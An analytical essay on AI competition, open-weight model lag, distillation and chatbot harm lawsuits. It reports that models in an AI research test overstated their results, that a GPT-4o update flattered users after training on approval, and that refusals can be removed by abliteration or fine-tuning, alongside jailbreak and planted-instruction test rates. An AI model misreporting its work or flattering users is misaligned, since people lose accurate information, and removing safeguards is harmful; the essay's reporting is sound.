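Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when every company followed the same recipe of more data and computing power. He argues that text for pretraining is running out and that progress again depends on new ideas. Testing an idea can take little computing power. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two graphics chips.

The scaling laws that Kaplan and McCandlish measured make this more plausible than the gap in money suggests. They found that 100 times as much compute lowered a model's loss by only about 21%. A small laboratory that found a way to lower the loss by that much at the same cost could therefore match a rival with 100 times its computing power. Most improvements are far smaller, but a method that let models learn as efficiently as a teenager would lower the loss by well over 21%.

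Large companies may also neglect a promising method because their current one works so well. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* makes this argument about diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once, while ordinary models write one token at a time. Radical invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in this view, and its example is not a strong one, because Google demonstrated a diffusion version of Gemini in May 2025. The leading companies can afford to try many methods at once, even if they devote most of their chips to one.

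### The case for the leaders

A better method helps an outsider only until the leaders copy it. A leader with 100 times the outsider's compute then regains its advantage. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without fully explaining how it worked. Google had a reasoning model by December, and Anthropic and xAI had theirs by February 2025. A small company would need much longer than those five months to raise $50 billion and build a data centre.

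SSI tries to prevent copying by publishing nothing, but employees can take ideas with them when they leave. In January 2026 Murati dismissed one of her co-founders, and within days that co-founder and three other researchers had gone to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. By November about a third of the team had left. Incumbents lose researchers too. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal and then joined OpenAI in June 2026, as The Information (2026) reported. This movement of researchers lets new companies start quickly but makes it hard for them to stay ahead.

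Some new methods might favour the leaders from the start. For example, a model that learns on the job needs people to give it work, which would favour OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion users, over SSI, which has no customers.

The leaders also use their own models for research. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of discovery. Mowshowitz describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using each model to help build the next. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If it succeeds, access to the strongest unreleased model could become an advantage that no start-up can buy, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2008.

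Epoch AI tested discovery more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

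This supports the outsiders on one point, because in that test a human idea was worth far more than anything the models invented. It is less reassuring about what happens next, because the newer models were better at trying to reproduce a method they knew of, which is what a copying competitor does. A single task also can't show how much models help researchers who already have good ideas.

OpenAI's published figures suggest that its research, at least, has sped up. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. With scaling alone, the decline would be expected to slow. The figures don't show how much of the speedup came from OpenAI's models and how much from its staff, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea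 that the leading developers have run out of improvements.

The next important idea could easily come from a small laboratory, but the first dangerous system to use it will more likely belong to a company that already has the chips. SSI is the most plausible exception. It has enough money to scale up an idea and says its only goal is superintelligence, so it might show outsiders nothing until it has something very powerful. Its chip contracts are among the few parts of its work that outsiders can see.

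### Start-ups that run on another developer's model

A start-up can also get striking results without training a frontier model. In early November 2026, Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The result means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The start-up's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The system ran on an Anthropic model that the public couldn't use.

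Two experiments would help to show which firm deserves the credit, a question that would also arise if the result had been a way into a power company's network. One would run the start-up's system on a weaker public model, and the other would give Anthropic's model the same problem without the start-up's system. The essential part would be the model if only the first attempt failed, and the start-up's system if only the second did.

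Nobody appears to have published either comparison for this proof. Other results that autumn suggest that the model mattered more. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude the same month, and Physical Superintelligence was one of several teams getting extraordinary mathematical results from Anthropic's models.

Each firm, though, controls something different that could help prevent harm. Physical Superintelligence chose the problem and designed the system that worked on it. A start-up that does this well may draw out abilities that the model's developer missed in its own tests, so the developer can't measure the model's danger by testing the model alone. Anthropic decided who could use an unreleased model and could withdraw it, which no developer can do with open weights.

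That control has limits. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A regulator trying to find where a dangerous result might come from would need Anthropic's customer list as well as its test results, and even Anthropic might not know what some customers were doing.

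## DeepSeek and the open-weight developers

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released the weights of R1, a model that solved hard mathematics problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. DeepSeek had no outside investors, so a forecaster who followed funding rounds would have missed it.

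### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released on 26 December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every parameter helps to process every token. In most layers of V3, a router instead picks eight out of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per active parameter per token the training compute was

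$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training a model the same size as V3 that used all its parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute. V3 took about ten times the compute of GPT-3 but less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. That was also below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

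To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model tries each question several times, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

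Suppose the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution or mark the reasoning. The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so the method needs questions of suitable difficulty.

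DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and start again after a mistake, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable solutions and then added more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the contest, compared with 79.2% for o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

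Those are DeepSeek's own figures, and R1 looks a little weaker on a broader measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis to find when a public proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach its score, which was OpenAI's preview of o1, not the finished model. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. R1 had therefore caught up very quickly, but with a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

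### What R1 cost, and who had noticed DeepSeek

DeepSeek estimated in its paper on V3 that the final training run cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Many news reports used this figure to say that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000. Neither sum covers earlier research, failed experiments, salaries or buying chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, but counting all of that as the cost of R1 would be just as misleading, because the servers could do years of other work.

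A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, but training costs were falling for everyone. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on the country where a competitor was based, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his comparison is sensible. DeepSeek also undercut OpenAI on price. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 cost about a thirtieth as much as o1.

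Specialists had noticed DeepSeek well before January. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. In November it previewed a reasoning model, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with Liang. When V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy wrote that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget".

Investors reacted a month later, on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The training cost that alarmed investors had been public since December, and R1 was a week old. Many investors wrongly predicted that developers would need fewer chips. Developers went on to buy far more, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion.

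Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington are still in the "DeepSeek shock" and act as if China were about to catch up, although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind.

### How to measure a lag

To say how many months behind a model is, a forecaster needs a common scale for models of different ages. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to solve this problem. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assume that

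$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 158 would score 83%, and one at 142 would score 17%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

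The method reduces each model to one number, which hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images.

On this scale, one can measure the gap in points on a given day or as the time since the best model had the follower's score. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average, or about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

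The lag in months depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It uses a generous rule, under which an open-weight model has caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag for early 2026 grows from four months to six. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, which makes 8 points a little over six months of progress.

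Separate tests of hacking ability give similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

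AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and based their latest figures on only one or two models, so the comparison doesn't show that the cyber lag shrank and then grew in 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

Open-weight models look worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The gap on both kinds was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

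The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more closely to public tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the effect in one model. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known public science test, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%). On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The tests cover different subjects, so Opus 4.8 may just be better at programming, but Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 only slightly below it in that area.

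Private tests could also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. Both kinds of benchmark leave out closed developers' unreleased models, which makes the followers look closer than they are.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. The 17-benchmark comparison measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it, so a new open-weight model can close a gap that had been open for almost a year. Raschka measures the lag on the day the weights come out, whereas Epoch AI averages it over every day in a period. If an open-weight model is two months behind at release and its successor arrives four months later, the older model is six months behind by then. The average lag over that period is four months,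 but measuring only on release days would give two.

How close Kimi K3 appears to the best US models depends on the benchmarks used. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 of that April. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. The list included no hacking, biology or advanced mathematics tests. K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark.

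| How the lag is measured | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out (Raschka) | 95 days |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |

The Intelligence Index gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks and work with tools, which are among K3's strengths. A business choosing a model for such work might reasonably use the shortest lag. A government worried about biological weapons shouldn't use any of these figures, because none of them measures help with such weapons.

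All of these lags measure how long followers took to match earlier models. Matching today's leader may take longer, and estimating how long requires a forecast. Scaling01 estimated from the trends at Moonshot and Z.ai that each would match Claude Mythos Preview on the ECI in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced the model.

Moonshot's next model may have caught up faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind on Raschka's index and had already passed Fable 5, a model close to Mythos Preview on the ECI. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

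A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability if the leaders are moving fast. In Bostrom's terms, a three-month lead is long if the takeoff is short enough. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the latest version of the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

### How long earlier breakthroughs took to copy

Other developers used to take much longer to catch up. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, but researchers elsewhere couldn't get the weights of a comparable model until Meta shared OPT-175B in May 2022. A few companies had trained similar models in between but kept them private. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier attributed the delay largely to the cost of computing and the shortage of engineers who could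 train such a large model.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

The decline is real but less steep than it looks. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were large advances that needed much bigger training runs, while Fable 5.1 was an update to a model less than three months old. The standard for "matched" also varies, since Meta set out to copy GPT-3, whereas Moonshot only had to equal Fable 5.1's score on an index. R1 is the best evidence that followers have become faster at copying new ideas, because o1 was the first model of its kind and OpenAI hadn't fully explained how it worked. But o1 was also an unusually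 easy breakthrough to copy, since DeepSeek already had a strong base model and needed little extra computing to teach it to reason.

Followers often match the leader's capabilities with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a little over 1% of its more speculative estimate for Grok 4. K2.5 still scored slightly higher on the ECI. Grok 4 had come out six months earlier, so Moonshot had better training methods available and knew what was achievable. It may also have learned directly from other companies' models.

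### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model, called the teacher, by saving its answers to many questions and training another model, called the student, to produce them token by token. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student can learn each step as well as the result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

DeepSeek found that a small model did far better when trained on examples prepared with a stronger model than when trained with reinforcement learning. It took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and gave it the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero, which brought it to 47.0% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it reached 72.6%.

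American companies accuse Chinese competitors of secretly distilling their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had accused seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

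According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators made Claude reveal its reasoning before it answered by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot presented Claude's replies as Kimi's.

The US government has made stronger accusations than the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy. They say DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

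China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back its companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek responded more specifically when it published R1 in *Nature*, saying that it hadn't deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 could have learned indirectly. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that an American company, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

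The numbers of exchanges are easily large enough to matter. DeepSeek's alleged 12.1 million exchanges are 15 times the number of examples it used to teach R1's skills to smaller models. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example, and some of the forwarded questions may just have given customers better answers. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it can't see what happened to the answers. It also has a commercial reason to attribute its competitors' progress to theft.

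Distillation alone is unlikely to explain the pace of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, and Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who agree. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied it, and R1-Zero learned to reason from checked answers. Kimi K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, in a contest to build attractive web pages, which is hard to explain if it only imitated Claude. Scaling01 concludes that distillation contributed something, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

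Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, which may provide a better test. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine as such defences improve. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies that autumn, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

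### Why a follower can matter more than the leader

As AISI points out, once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never again ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can train the model to stop refusing requests, or use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it from the weights.

An open-weight developer that trails the leader may therefore determine when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone. If the leader restricts a model that can break into well-defended networks, and an open-weight model matches it six months later, defenders have six months to find and fix their weaknesses. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, but warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026.

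An attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts with either Opus model or 8,400 with V4 Pro. More attempts don't fully make up for lower ability. V4 Pro didn't get as far through the simulated network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. But for attacks V4 Pro is able to carry out, its low price may matter more than how its ability ranks against other models.

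Low prices also attract ordinary businesses. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), and the start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching most of its work to a model from China's MiniMax. Any flaw in a model spreads to the businesses that adopt it, and the developer can't force them to install a corrected version.

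US government tests have found weak safeguards in these models even before anyone modifies them. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

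GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the 31 published attacks that CAISI tried took control of it. But it never refused to develop working attacks on known software flaws when CAISI didn't say the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested only what people could get by prompting, so it treats its results as a lower limit on misuse.

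Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. By 16 October, Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking. Later that month, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost many criminals could afford. Software companies often publish a fix shortly before they distribute it, and that interval was safer when few people could exploit the flaw so quickly.

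Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different victims, since a technology company can rebuild its defences much faster than a hospital. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews reportedly don't yet cover open-weight models.

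## Harm from ChatGPT, Character.AI and Grok

The best-documented injuries of the past three years involve closed chatbots that anyone could use on a phone, while worries about open-weight models are mainly about what attackers might do with them. Several families blame chatbots for a child's death, and users of Elon Musk's social network X had Grok make millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks. Researchers could count the pictures, but the evidence on the deaths comes mostly from lawsuits, which give one side's account. Neither of the two best-known cases has produced a verdict.

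### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them written by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to several, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that she alleged the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, that it drew Sewell away from his family, and that the platform didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself.

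Garcia also sued Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men in 2024. Google argued that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing its product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

In May 2025 the judge let the negligence and product liability claims go ahead. According to SoftwareSeni, the court found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care because the risks of such humanlike software were foreseeable. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what happened. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbot caused a death or how much Google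 was to blame.

If Garcia's account is right, the main cause was Character.AI's choice to build a companion product, which does well when people keep talking. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe, by contrast, leaves once they have it. Character.AI's 12 million monthly users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued in January 2026, alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and offered characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

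Character.AI needed a fluent model that could stay in character, but it didn't have or need a frontier model. A voice assistant of the 2010s couldn't have kept up a romance for months. Staying in character can itself be harmful. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 because a character had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number.

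Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for people under 18 in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

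Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it harder to say which developer is responsible. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder for the app and the models as Smirks and Pangs, which offered just over $32 million in cash and other benefits. State officials say the buyer was formed one day before Character.AI picked it as a preliminary bidder. Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If a Delaware judge approves the sale at a hearing due to start on 7 December, the models will continue under an owner that had no part in the original decisions. Disney, which had once demanded that Character.AI remove its characters because some of the chatbots were harmful to children, is paying $20 million for a licence to the technology.

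### ChatGPT and the Raine case

Adam Raine, a Californian, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing ended the conversations. In the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

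OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also said in its reply to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages, a pattern in the conversation may influence the next reply more than what the model learned from much shorter training examples.

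Long conversations would be risky even without this weakness. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of messages about self-harm, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it responds safely to all 377 is

$$0.99^{377} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2%. A developer that tested single messages would see a score of 99% and might think the product was ready.

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and had already surpassed with its reasoning models. A less capable chatbot might have held his attention for less time, but nothing in the case required a frontier model. OpenAI's later tests suggest that training matters more than capability. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time, and the October version did so 91% of the time.

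In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, over the family's objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December. They now include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

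A central legal question is whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI has argued in another case that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a product.

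That other case concerns an 18-year-old who killed eight people in an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold for doing so, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The alleged failure was a decision OpenAI's staff made after its software had flagged the conversations.

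The attack led to 41 lawsuits, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints against OpenAI in two days of October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. One private plaintiff, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

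### The flattery update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. Users posted screenshots in which ChatGPT praised terrible business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

It traced the problem to training for approval. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the rewards that shaped the model. People tend to like agreement, so the votes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The invented scores below show how a modest change in weight can reverse what a model learns.

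| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Users' approval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Total if approval counts for 10%** | **0.68** | **0.63** |
| **Total if approval counts for 30%** | **0.64** | **0.69** |

In this example, the flattering reply scores higher once approval counts for more than 20%. OpenAI's automated tests hadn't measured flattery, and users in trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results instead.

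About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT that spring, and nobody knows how many the update hurt. It can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death, which happened two weeks before the update was released. The families' lawyers make a broader claim, that GPT-4o was too agreeable the whole time it was available. The experience of Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, supports this better than the screenshots do, because it came after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. According to the *New York Times*, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics.

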